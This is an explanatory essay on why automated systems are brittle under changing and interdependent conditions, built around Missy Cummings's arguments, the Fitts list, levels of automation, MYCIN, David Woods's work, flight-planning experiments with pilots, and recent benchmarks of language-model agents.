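# Why automated systems struggle with changing and interdependent tasks: brittleness, automation surprise and the arguments of Missy Cummings

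## Background: automation, supervision and the division of work

Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have long argued that automated systems are brittle. The systems perform well in the conditions their designers planned for, but their performance drops sharply outside them. These researchers consider the problem worst when conditions change during a task or when the parts of the task depend closely on one another. An automated system is any machine or program, from a thermostat to an AI model, that does all or part of a task a person would otherwise do.

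Writers on AI still cite a 2009 handbook chapter by Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and Sylvain Bruni for the claim that automated systems are typically brittle and cope badly with dynamic or highly interdependent situations. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cites it this way in a scheme for deciding whether AI should do a task alone, advise a person, or work with one back and forth. The chapter's own claim was narrower. It was about planning software, and it called the optimization algorithm brittle because the algorithm can weigh only the variables its designers thought to include. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) made the same point in almost the same words. A remark about one family of software now serves as general advice on AI, including systems that did not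 exist when Cummings wrote it, and it is far from obvious that it carries over.

Before she studied automation, Cummings was a US Navy officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999 and one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots, according to her George Mason University profile. The profile also lists a doctorate in systems engineering from the University of Virginia. In McKinsey Global Institute's *From fighter pilot to robotics pioneer*, a 2021 interview, she recalled that about one person a month died during her roughly three years flying fighters, all in training accidents. She blamed aircraft that demanded more than a pilot's mind could handle. She taught at MIT for ten years, moved her laboratory to Duke University, and later served as senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator. She is now a professor at George Mason and directs its autonomy and robotics center, a post that Duncombe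 (2026) confirmed in *Q&A* in September 2026.

### Kinds of automated system

Much of the argument depends on the kind of machine doing the work. An optimization algorithm searches possible solutions for the one that scores best on a measure its designers chose, such as least total delay, within limits they wrote in, such as the fuel on board. It does not account for anything they left out.

A machine-learning system gets its rules from examples. A training procedure adjusts many numerical weights until the system's outputs fit the examples well. The system's behavior is much harder to predict in cases unlike any of those examples.

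A language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text. A language-model agent is a program that connects a language model to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The agent repeatedly chooses a step and takes in the result, so it can change its plan partway through a task.

Cummings also separates "automated" from "autonomous" systems, though she thinks the boundary is blurred. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, she used a thermostat as an example. An automated thermostat follows a clear rule and turns the heat on below a set temperature. An autonomous one would guess what the owner wants from the time of day, their routine and whether they are wearing a sweater. A wrong guess about a sweater does little harm, but a car that misjudges whether the object ahead is a pedestrian can kill someone, and she draws her line where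 uncertainty becomes harmful.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. An early work on the subject, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the time, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, many underwater jobs were different every time, and nobody could yet build a robot to do them without human help.

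A system that T. L. Brooks was developing at MIT in the same period illustrates the arrangement. To have a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then entered a short program for the arm to grip the nut, turn it 180 degrees, pull it outward slightly and measure the force. If the force was above a set threshold, the nut was still on, so the arm moved back, let go and began the cycle again. A lower reading meant the nut was free, and the program ended. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick, or stop everything with a button. The program tested only the force, so the operator had to notice any other problem.

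Airliners now fly under much the same arrangement. Cummings told the McKinsey Global Institute that pilots touch the stick for about three and a half minutes of an Airbus flight and about seven minutes of a Boeing one.

### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which parts of a task go to people, which to machines and which to both. The best-known attempt at general rules for it comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten psychologists advising a US government board on the future air-traffic system. They considered everything from fully automatic control to human controllers with better displays. To help choose between these options, they listed what people and machines each did better. This became known as the Fitts list, after Paul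 Fitts, who edited the report.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
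| Inductive reasoning (drawing general principles from particular facts) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the group's claims rested on measurement. In one flight experiment the group cited, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, who then took 1.55 seconds on average to start correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. The group admitted that other claims were little better than informed opinion. It also cautioned, when listing what humans did better, that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. That caution was wise, since machine-learning systems now routinely recognize patterns in images and speech.

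The entry on improvisation is an early form of the brittleness claim. Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine has only as much flexibility as its designers built into it, while a person with an odd problem will try one approach after another. As an example, they said that automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely when overloaded in disasters, while people who knew the work believed human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. The group doubted that the difference held universally and asked for research to check it.

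Fitts and colleagues were much firmer about monitoring. People with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who must take over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing just before it. The group therefore wanted machines to monitor people, for instance with equipment that would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Supervisory control mostly reversed this arrangement by having people monitor machines.

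Later critics objected that the list treats people and machines as interchangeable parts. Cummings reports the complaint that it gives engineers a possibly mistaken justification for replacing people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stressed that automation changes what people do as well as taking work from them. A pilot using an autopilot does less flying and more monitoring, and the 1951 group thought people were bad at monitoring.

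### Levels of automation

Function allocation need not be all or nothing. Levels of automation form a scale from fully manual work to a machine that decides and acts alone. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, and this is the ten-step version that Parasuraman and colleagues used:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
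| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

A navigation app that shows a driver a single route is at level 4, because the driver can ignore it. The Patriot missile-defence system, as Cummings and Bruni describe it, is at level 6, because the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the launch before the system fires. Automatic emergency braking in a car comes close to level 10 while it operates. The system detects an obstacle and brakes without proposing anything or waiting for consent, which makes sense when a driver needs about half a second just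 to react.

A single number can obscure differences between the parts of a task, though. Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can have its own level of automation. The same system might gather weather reports with no human involvement but only suggest what to do about them. In the research that Irons and colleagues reviewed, automating the decision brought fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other stages. They also note a long-running objection that the levels reveal little about how a person and a machine work as a team. Cummings grants that the scales are imperfect, but argues that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria and that they gave engineers a language for comparing designs.

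### Three sources of complexity

How much to automate also depends on the task, and calling a task "complex" is too vague to help much. Irons and colleagues use Robert Wood's 1986 framework, which separates three sources of difficulty. Component complexity comes from the number and variety of a task's steps and information sources. Coordinative complexity arises when the parts of a task depend on one another's order, timing or results. Dynamic complexity arises when the world changes during the task, so whoever is doing it must keep watching and adapting.

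A case from Cummings and Bruni's chapter has all three. Bad weather closes an airport to several aircraft at once. Air-traffic controllers need to know immediately which other airports each aircraft can reach on its remaining fuel, which of those can handle that type of aircraft, how busy each airport will be, and whether the new routes conflict.

The component complexity comes from the amount of information to look up and combine. If five aircraft could each go to any of four alternate airports, numbers chosen only for illustration, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 possible plans before anyone had checked fuel or runways. A person cannot go through them all in time, but a computer can do it almost instantly. Cummings and Bruni had no doubt that automation should be used for this job.

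Now suppose that each alternate has room for only two of the five aircraft. The number of workable plans drops to 600, but more importantly, nobody can settle one aircraft's destination without considering the others. If two aircraft with plenty of fuel take both places at the nearest airport, a third that can reach only that airport has nowhere to go. This interdependence is coordinative complexity, which an optimization algorithm handles well if the program includes the links between the choices. The algorithm does badly if a link is missing, for example because nobody entered the fact that two alternates share a fuel supplier.

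Meanwhile the storm moves. Each waiting aircraft burns fuel, so it can reach fewer and fewer airports, and flights from elsewhere may be filling the places at those airports. A plan that was the best of the 600 when the computer produced it can be impossible twenty minutes later. The computer can recalculate, but only with the information it has received about the storm, the fuel and the free places.

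The studies that Irons and colleagues draw on found that AI support can make a complex task easier for the person who has to decide. They also found that more complex tasks are less suited to full automation and make the machine's errors harder for a person to spot and correct.

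## What brittleness means, and how it differs from unreliability

Researchers apply the word "brittle" to systems as varied as speech recognition, hospitals, the space shuttle program and Cummings and Bruni's planning software. In its most useful sense, brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when conditions leave a system's operating envelope, which is the range of conditions the system was designed or trained for and has been shown to work in.

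### The expert systems of the 1980s

The word "brittle" became common in AI with expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge, often as a few hundred if-then rules. Many did their narrow job well. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually could not detect when a case was outside it.

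One of McCarthy's examples was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. Used as intended, it scored better than practicing physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. It had rules about bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but nothing in it represented death. If a doctor entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died long before then because the diarrhea also needs treatment.

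A year later, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, made the same complaint about large software in general, which they called brittle when it met problems its builders had not foreseen. They proposed to spend a decade building a store of everyday knowledge for programs to fall back on, including basic facts such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, described an expert system as working on a high plateau until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, where it drops steeply into incompetence. "Brittleness" now usually refers to that drop rather than to McCarthy's point that the programs were hard to extend.

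### Three definitions

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) argued in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that systems are brittle because their designers cannot foresee every scenario that will come up in use. Their flight-planning experiments tested how well a person who makes the final decision can compensate for what the designers missed. This explanation fits hand-written software, such as the airport planner that had no information about the shared fuel supplier.

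It suits machine learning less well, because there a designer can foresee a problem and still not fix it. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. One of her examples is speech software that recognizes a sentence spoken by a New Yorker but not the same sentence spoken by someone in Appalachia. Engineers know that accents exist, but the software's assumption about how people talk came from its training examples, not from a rule someone wrote.

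Engineers usually respond to brittleness by collecting more examples, but Cummings doubts that they can collect enough to cover new sensors and conditions. For example, a branch that hides part of a traffic sign can cause a vision system to fail, so engineers gather pictures of half-hidden signs. Each new sensor and each new set of conditions then requires another large amount of data. She thinks the underlying problem is that these systems lack a kind of reasoning that more examples would not supply.

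David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, describes brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries for handling change. Because this definition does not refer to a designer or an algorithm, it applies as readily to an emergency room as to a computer. Observers can look for brittleness by checking how fast performance falls at the boundary. The boundary may be sharp or blurred, it moves as conditions change, and the people in charge often misjudge where it is.

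The definitions do not always apply to the same cases. A designer may fail to foresee a scenario that the system then handles well, and in that case the system was not brittle. Woods's description is therefore the better test of whether a system is brittle, and the other two help explain why it is.

### Two systems with the same average

An invented example shows how much an average score can hide. System A is right in 99.5% of cases inside its envelope and 20% of cases outside it. System B is right in 95.5% of cases everywhere. If *q* is the fraction of cases outside A's envelope, A's overall accuracy in percent is

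99.5 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q* = 99.5 − 79.5*q*

| Cases outside A's envelope | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| 5% | about 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 10% | about 91.6% | 95.5% |
| 30% | about 75.7% | 95.5% |

When 5% of cases fall outside A's envelope, A and B each make about 45 errors in 1,000 cases. But 40 of A's errors fall among the 50 outside cases, while B's are spread evenly. Each additional percentage point of outside cases lowers A's accuracy by about 0.8 points. By the time its accuracy reaches 75.7%, the program is still the same, and the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of cases.

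A benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems for comparing AI systems, contains such a mix. If every problem came from inside A's envelope, A would easily beat B, with one error in 200 against about one in 22. A buyer who expects storms, unusual customers or new regulations might still be better off with B. To choose sensibly, the buyer needs to know A's accuracy inside and outside the envelope and to estimate how often real cases will fall outside it. The estimate is harder to get because it requires predicting real-world conditions.

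Benchmark scores overstate what AI systems can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks often use only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models toward the test. They tested models on the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the top two on Epoch's capability index, met the group's standard for employees.

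We would expect a gap like this from brittle systems, but it doesn't prove that these systems are brittle. Real work may be harder than the tests, and doing somewhat worse on harder tasks is not the same as failing abruptly. An overall score can also hide differences in skill. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on Epoch's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Showing brittleness requires changing the conditions while keeping the task the same.

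Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take roughly this approach in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They give an agent a set of tasks, then repeat them with the wording changed, the data fields in a different order or a tool that times out. The robustness score is the new accuracy divided by the old, capped at 1. If every case moved outside A's envelope, A would score about 0.2 and B would score 1.

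Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They identified consistency and predictability as most in need of work, which suggests that robustness was not these agents' worst problem. But the robustness tests involved only mild changes. An agent that understands "end my plan" as well as "cancel my subscription" might still collapse in a situation unlike anything in its training.

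### Errors, broken parts and changed inputs

A system that is right 60% of the time under all conditions is poor but not brittle. Brittleness is one kind of unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues also count inconsistent results, confidence that does not match performance, and errors that do serious harm. They add that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its operating limits, so a simple machine with a known, narrow job may be the safer choice.

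Brittleness also differs from component failure, because every part may be working as built when a brittle system fails. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, describes automation that did the right thing for its model of the world when the actual world was different. MYCIN's rules ran as written in the cholera case. A spare part guards against a breakdown, but a second copy of MYCIN would have given the same advice. The two problems can combine, as when a failed sensor sends a working program readings that its designers never planned for.

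Machine-learning researchers use "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs a system learned from and the inputs it receives in use. Such a shift can expose brittleness, which is a weakness in the system itself. If both A and B learned from work with 5% outside cases, the rise to 30% is a shift for both, but only A performs worse. A brittle system can run for years without trouble if its conditions hold steady, so a clean record may only mean that the system hasn't faced different conditions.

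### Graceful extensibility

Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch its performance when a surprise takes it past its boundary. This differs from having a wide envelope. Engineers can widen an envelope by preparing for more kinds of disturbance, but it will still have a boundary, and graceful extensibility concerns what happens there.

Woods uses emergency rooms as an example. Staff adapt to ordinary swings in the number of patients, but a mass-casualty event can exceed what the normal arrangements can absorb. To cope, a hospital has to bring in new resources and change its priorities and who works with whom, and it needs something in reserve to do this. Woods uses the term "saturation" for the point at which current demands have used up that reserve and the system can't respond to anything further. He therefore offers a second, more practical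 definition of brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation.

A reserve can also fail for reasons other than size. Responses may come too slowly as problems spread, or groups pursuing their own goals may get in one another's way. People may also stick to an old approach after the evidence no longer supports it. Woods puts the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in this last category because pressure to keep production going led those responsible to discount signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries.

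Woods's evidence comes mainly from case studies of hospitals, military history and computer operations, so it is better at showing how people stretch a system than how often they succeed. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he also argues that systems are more brittle than their owners realize, because people make up for the systems' limits without being noticed. If so, a machine's service record partly reflects the work of a company's staff, and the company may discover this after cutting them. But the argument is hard to disprove if any failure counts as brittleness and success is always credited to hidden human help, so it needs direct evidence that somebody stepped in.

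### Hard cases

Suppose that system A could detect every case outside its envelope, stop, and ask a person. If 5% of cases were outside, it would hand over 50 in every 1,000 and make about five errors in the rest. The work it finishes alone would still drop to nothing at the boundary, but it would hardly be brittle in terms of the harm it does, provided that someone competent was free to take over and the task could wait. If 30% of cases were outside, the person would receive 300 instead of 50 and might reach saturation, and some tasks, such as flying an aircraft, can't wait.

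Detecting the boundary is also difficult. When a doctor entered a bacterium that MYCIN did not have on file, the program returned "unrecognized response" and went no further. It gave no such warning about cholera. A program can easily check whether a name is on its list, but has much more difficulty detecting when a listed name appears in the wrong kind of case. Rabanser and colleagues test for a similar ability by checking whether an agent reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

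A system that fails at random, like B, is unreliable but not brittle, and it needs a different remedy. If B's errors are independent between runs, running it three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate from 4.5% to about 0.6%. Voting would not help A outside its envelope if A misread the same case the same way each time. If A's errors there were independent, voting would make A less accurate, since the majority would be right only about 10% of the time.

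Human experts can also be brittle by this definition, for example when they give confident, bad advice in someone else's field. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that human expertise has limits, but they thought people's competence was broader and declined more gradually beyond those limits. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with the manufacturer's other products, and finally on switching the circuit off and on or shaking it. Lenat and Feigenbaum offered this view as a hypothesis, with less evidence than they had for the value of specialist knowledge. Language models have since picked up a great deal of general knowledge from text, so their performance on unfamiliar problems probably declines more gradually than MYCIN's did.

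### Whether everything is brittle somewhere

Woods holds that all systems have boundaries, and *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) extends the risk of brittleness to "all agents at all scales". The concept is useful even though it applies to every system, just as engineers need to know that copper bends before it breaks, although both copper and glass break under enough force. Systems differ in how sharply their performance falls past the boundary, how often ordinary use takes them there, and how much warning they give.

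The skeptic is right about two careless uses of "brittle." Saying that a program failed because it was brittle only redescribes the failure; the explanation is the missing fuel supplier or the missing accent. And people can call any failure brittle if they draw the envelope after an accident so that the accident falls outside it. They have to state the envelope first and then see what happens beyond it.

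This was easy with MYCIN, because its designers could name the infections it covered, but it is much harder with a general-purpose language model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges one of the newest models to be close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, yet "jagged", meaning that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that these weaknesses no longer show up as simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. A claim that such a model is brittle should therefore specify the change in conditions and measure the drop in performance.

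## Changing conditions: why a plan stops fitting the world

Cummings and Bruni had ordinary changes in mind when they called optimizers brittle. A storm or an enemy force moves while people are still carrying out the computer's plan. Their argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. An optimization algorithm weighs only the variables that its designers judged important and could express as numbers.
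2. In an uncertain setting, designers cannot list in advance every variable that might affect the result.
3. Constraints and variables change during the task, so the best plan changes too.
4. The plan that the computer ranks first may therefore be a poor one in the actual situation.
5. When time is short, a robust plan that is good enough and quick to reach is therefore often better than one that takes long computation and may rest on wrong assumptions.

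A hand-written optimizer accounts only for what its designers put in, almost by definition. Designers will almost certainly leave something out, but most omissions make no difference. The airport planner can safely ignore the color of the aircraft, for example. An omission matters only if it changes which plan ranks first, and Cummings and Bruni do not estimate how often that happens. They therefore conclude only that the computed plan may be poor. That is a good reason to check the plan, but it doesn't show that a person would have made a better one.

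Missing variables and changing conditions are also separate problems. Fresh data would correct an airport planner's outdated information about the storm, but it would not add the missing fuel supplier to the plan.

Cummings and Bruni add that the meaning of "optimal" is unclear under uncertainty. One plan may save the most fuel if the forecast holds, while another keeps everyone safe if the forecast is wrong. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can calculate which plan is better.

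### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for taking the first option that meets minimum standards, instead of searching for the best one. A controller who has to divert an aircraft might require a long enough runway, a free gate and 45 minutes of fuel left on arrival. The controller checks airports one by one and stops at the first that meets all three requirements, even though the next might have been closer.

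A controller's rule can beat an optimizer because searching for a better route takes time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft circling an airport burns 40 kg of fuel a minute, and that an optimizer takes ten minutes longer than the rule to find a route that uses 300 kg less. The aircraft burns 400 kg during those ten minutes, so it uses 100 kg more fuel overall. The optimizer saves fuel only if it takes less than seven and a half extra minutes.

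Computers can now plan for small problems, such as the five diverted aircraft, with almost no delay. Large problems still take longer, because every additional aircraft multiplies the number of possible plans. The delay has also returned with language models, which may reason for minutes before they act.

Planning quickly only helps with changing conditions, though. A quick plan that overlooks the shared fuel supplier fails for the same reason as a slow one, and a controller who trusts a wrong forecast can satisfice and still send an aircraft into a storm. Robustness, which Cummings and Bruni also include in their conclusion, therefore matters as much as speed. Spare fuel, for example, helps with a broken fuel truck, a closed runway or a sick passenger, and nobody has to foresee which will happen. But it adds weight to every flight, including the many on which nothing goes wrong.

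### The flight-planning experiments

Fifteen years before Cummings and Bruni's chapter, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reported a test of what pilots do when a planner of this kind gives bad advice. The 30 airline pilots who took part had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours on the study, half of it in training, and decided what an aircraft should do in four cases of bad weather.

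Layton and colleagues assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of a planning program. All three showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and worked out fuel and arrival time for any route. They differed in how much of the planning the computer did:

- With the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes from one navigation point to the next.
- With the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits.
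- With the automatic version, the computer proposed a route, free of any forecast turbulence or precipitation, as soon as it detected a problem. Pilots could still change the limits or draw a route themselves.

| Case | Choice counted (out of 10 pilots) | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route, close to the north side of a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
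| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm, the efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm, quicker but riskier | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Layton and colleagues built Case 3 around a known weakness in the software, which treated the weather forecast as certain. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, and one in the aircraft's path reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's ceiling. The program looked for the shortest route without forecast turbulence or precipitation and found one to the east, through a gap between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have closed the gap. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, the same program proposed a better route to the west.

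The four pilots who took the eastern route with the automatic version had not blindly accepted it. Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of the on-request pilots. Several of them considered a western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then fell back on the computer's first suggestion and showed no sign of asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards he would have preferred to go west. The sketching pilot who went east had chosen one point at a time and never compared the two directions as a whole. He also said in the debriefing that west was clearly better.

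Smith, McCoy and colleagues described the result more strikingly in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a version of the study written for NASA, where they wrote that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues gave no significance test for this comparison, and Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30. If the design had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly three experiments out of ten.

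Case 1 provides firmer evidence that the computer's suggestions changed how pilots thought about the forecast. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took the one it offered, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north. Layton and colleagues calculated that the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below 0.004. The sketching pilots had to look closely at the point where their route turned past the storm, and they began to wonder whether the storm might move. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it looked fine. All of these routes were reasonable, so the lack of attention to the forecast did no harm in this case.

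In Case 2 the computer did better than the pilots. The storm looked smaller to the south, but that side had headwinds. Four of the sketching pilots went south anyway, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. People leave out variables too, even when the information is one click away, and three pilots in the group had never opened the wind display. In Case 3 one sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

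Case 4 had no clearly right answer. The northern route saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving that way, and the pilots disagreed about whether the saving was worth the risk. Their choices did not clearly differ between the three versions of the program. Every plan that pilots chose in Cases 1, 2 and 4 was acceptable, so the software led to bad choices only where its designers knew it would give bad advice.

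Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, had repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground. Drawing on both groups, Smith and colleagues concluded that a computer's suggestion markedly affects a person's decision if it arrives while the person is still sizing up the problem. It changes how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the alternatives, and a poor suggestion can push them strongly toward a poor decision.

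The source of the error in Case 3 matters for Cummings and Bruni's argument. Smith and colleagues list three sources of brittleness besides unforeseen scenarios: designers may deliberately simplify the problem because of cost, time or the limits of technology, misjudge how the system will behave, or make mistakes when they build it. In Case 3, the designers knew that forecasts can be wrong but left this out because they saw no workable way to reason about such uncertainty at the time. The case therefore illustrates what happens when an optimizer lacks a variable, but it is poor evidence that designers can't think of every variable.

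Case 1 is better evidence for that claim. Layton and colleagues had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, and had designed Case 3 to show it. They admit that they did not foresee the same effect in Case 1, even though they had already identified the relevant variable.

### Replanning and its limits

The most obvious way to handle changing conditions is to make a new plan whenever something changes. Airlines have always done this. Smith and colleagues noted in the NASA report that crews rarely follow the original flight plan exactly. They contrasted crews with the computer planners of the time, which completed the whole plan before acting on any of it. People tend to start with a loose plan and settle the details as they go.

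Current software has largely caught up. TIME described an AI program that proposed a different route for a flight because a storm near Oklahoma City would probably become a thunderstorm around takeoff and military exercises would close the airspace north of Amarillo. The dispatcher, who had 21 years in the job, judged the new route safer and more efficient. According to Aerospace America, Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from a program called Flyways in a six-month trial that began in 2020, and the airline then bought a license. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the other 68% were bad advice, too small a gain to bother with, or good advice that a busy dispatcher passed over.

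Changes in the best plan matter much less if a computer can find the new one in a second. But the new plan can still be wrong if the computer's information is old. A storm moving at 30 knots is five nautical miles from where a ten-minute-old radar picture shows it, and recalculating every second from that picture does not reduce the error. A new plan also cannot recover fuel that the aircraft has already burned.

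A planner can also keep switching between plans. Suppose two routes around a storm differ by two minutes, each weather update reverses which one is faster, and switching adds five minutes. A planner that always picks the faster route and ignores that delay will send the aircraft back and forth, and lose more time than if it had kept to either route. The usual remedy is to switch only when the expected saving exceeds the time lost in switching, here five minutes. If the threshold is set much higher, the planner will keep a plan that no longer makes sense.

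The work of switching plans is easy to underestimate because much of it falls on other people. In *Managing variability*, Munro and Mogford studied dispatchers at three US airlines and found that the dispatchers had to recalculate fuel whenever other parts of the plan changed. They did this during other planning and monitoring, with frequent interruptions, and it added to their workload and gave them more chances to make mistakes. A computer can easily produce a new route, but the crew, the controllers and the destination airport all have to adjust to it.

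### Planning for uncertainty

The software in Case 3 would have given better advice if it had allowed for a wrong forecast. Optimization under uncertainty does this by considering several possible futures instead of one, usually with a probability for each.

A simplified version of the choice in Case 3, with invented numbers, shows the effect. The eastern route takes 240 minutes if the gap between the storms stays open. If the gap closes, the aircraft has to turn back and go around, which adds 90 minutes. The western route takes 260 minutes either way. If *p* is the probability that the gap closes, the expected time in minutes for the eastern route is

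240 + 90*p*

A planner that treats the forecast as certain sets *p* to zero and goes east to save 20 minutes. The two routes take the same time on average when 90*p* = 20, or *p* is about 22%. At 30%, the eastern route takes 267 minutes on average, and the planner should go west.

Someone still has to decide what the planner should aim for. At a probability of 10%, the eastern route has the better average, at 249 minutes, but its worst case is 330 minutes, compared with 260 for the western route. The choice of route therefore depends on whether the planner is set to minimize the average or the worst case. The example counts only time, but a realistic version would also need a figure for the danger of being caught between two storms. People disagree about such figures, as the pilots did in Case 4.

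Optimization under uncertainty answers part of the claim that designers can't list everything that matters. It deals well with known variables whose values are unknown, so designers don't need to know where the storm will go as long as they can describe where it might go. But they can't assign a probability to something they haven't thought of. If the planner's model leaves out the possibility that airports run out of fuel, the planner will produce the same average whether or not the destination has any.

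### Systems that learn

Machine learning challenges the premise that an optimizer weighs only what its designers chose, because a learning system can pick up patterns that no designer wrote down. If flights to a certain airport tend to run late on Friday evenings, a program trained on past flights may plan for the delay even if no one on the design team noticed it.

The data still has to contain some trace of the pattern. The program can't learn about fuel shortages from records that include neither fuel deliveries nor their effects, and it can learn little about a kind of disruption that has never happened. A program that learns is therefore limited by what its training examples cover rather than by what its designers thought of. This is an improvement when the examples are rich, and they can cover far more than any designer's list. But the gaps are harder to find, because an engineer can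 read a list of variables and notice that fuel supply is missing, while nobody can easily read through millions of numerical weights.

### Language-model agents in changing environments

Much of Cummings and Bruni's argument does not apply to a language-model agent. The agent has no fixed list of variables, so if it reads in an email that two airports share a fuel supplier, it can take this into account even though no programmer planned for it. It can also replan at every step. Whether it notices a change and responds in time has to be tested by experiment.

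Most tests of agents don't measure how well they handle changing conditions, because nothing in the test changes unless the agent changes it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which events also happen independently of the agent. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one task, the agent arranges to meet a friend to view a property, and has to update the calendar if the friend writes back to suggest another time. In another, it must message several colleagues to ask who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model reasons, so slow reasoning uses up time in the task. An automatic checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with the actions that human annotators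 specified.

When Froger and colleagues first ran the test, the best model, GPT-5, completed 42% of the tasks. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reported an overall score of 56.4% for GPT-5.5, although the two averages may not cover the same categories. GPT-5.5 completed 96.2% of the tasks that required finding information and 79.4% of those that required a long series of actions, but only 55.0% of those that required adapting to new events and 4.4% of those with time limits.

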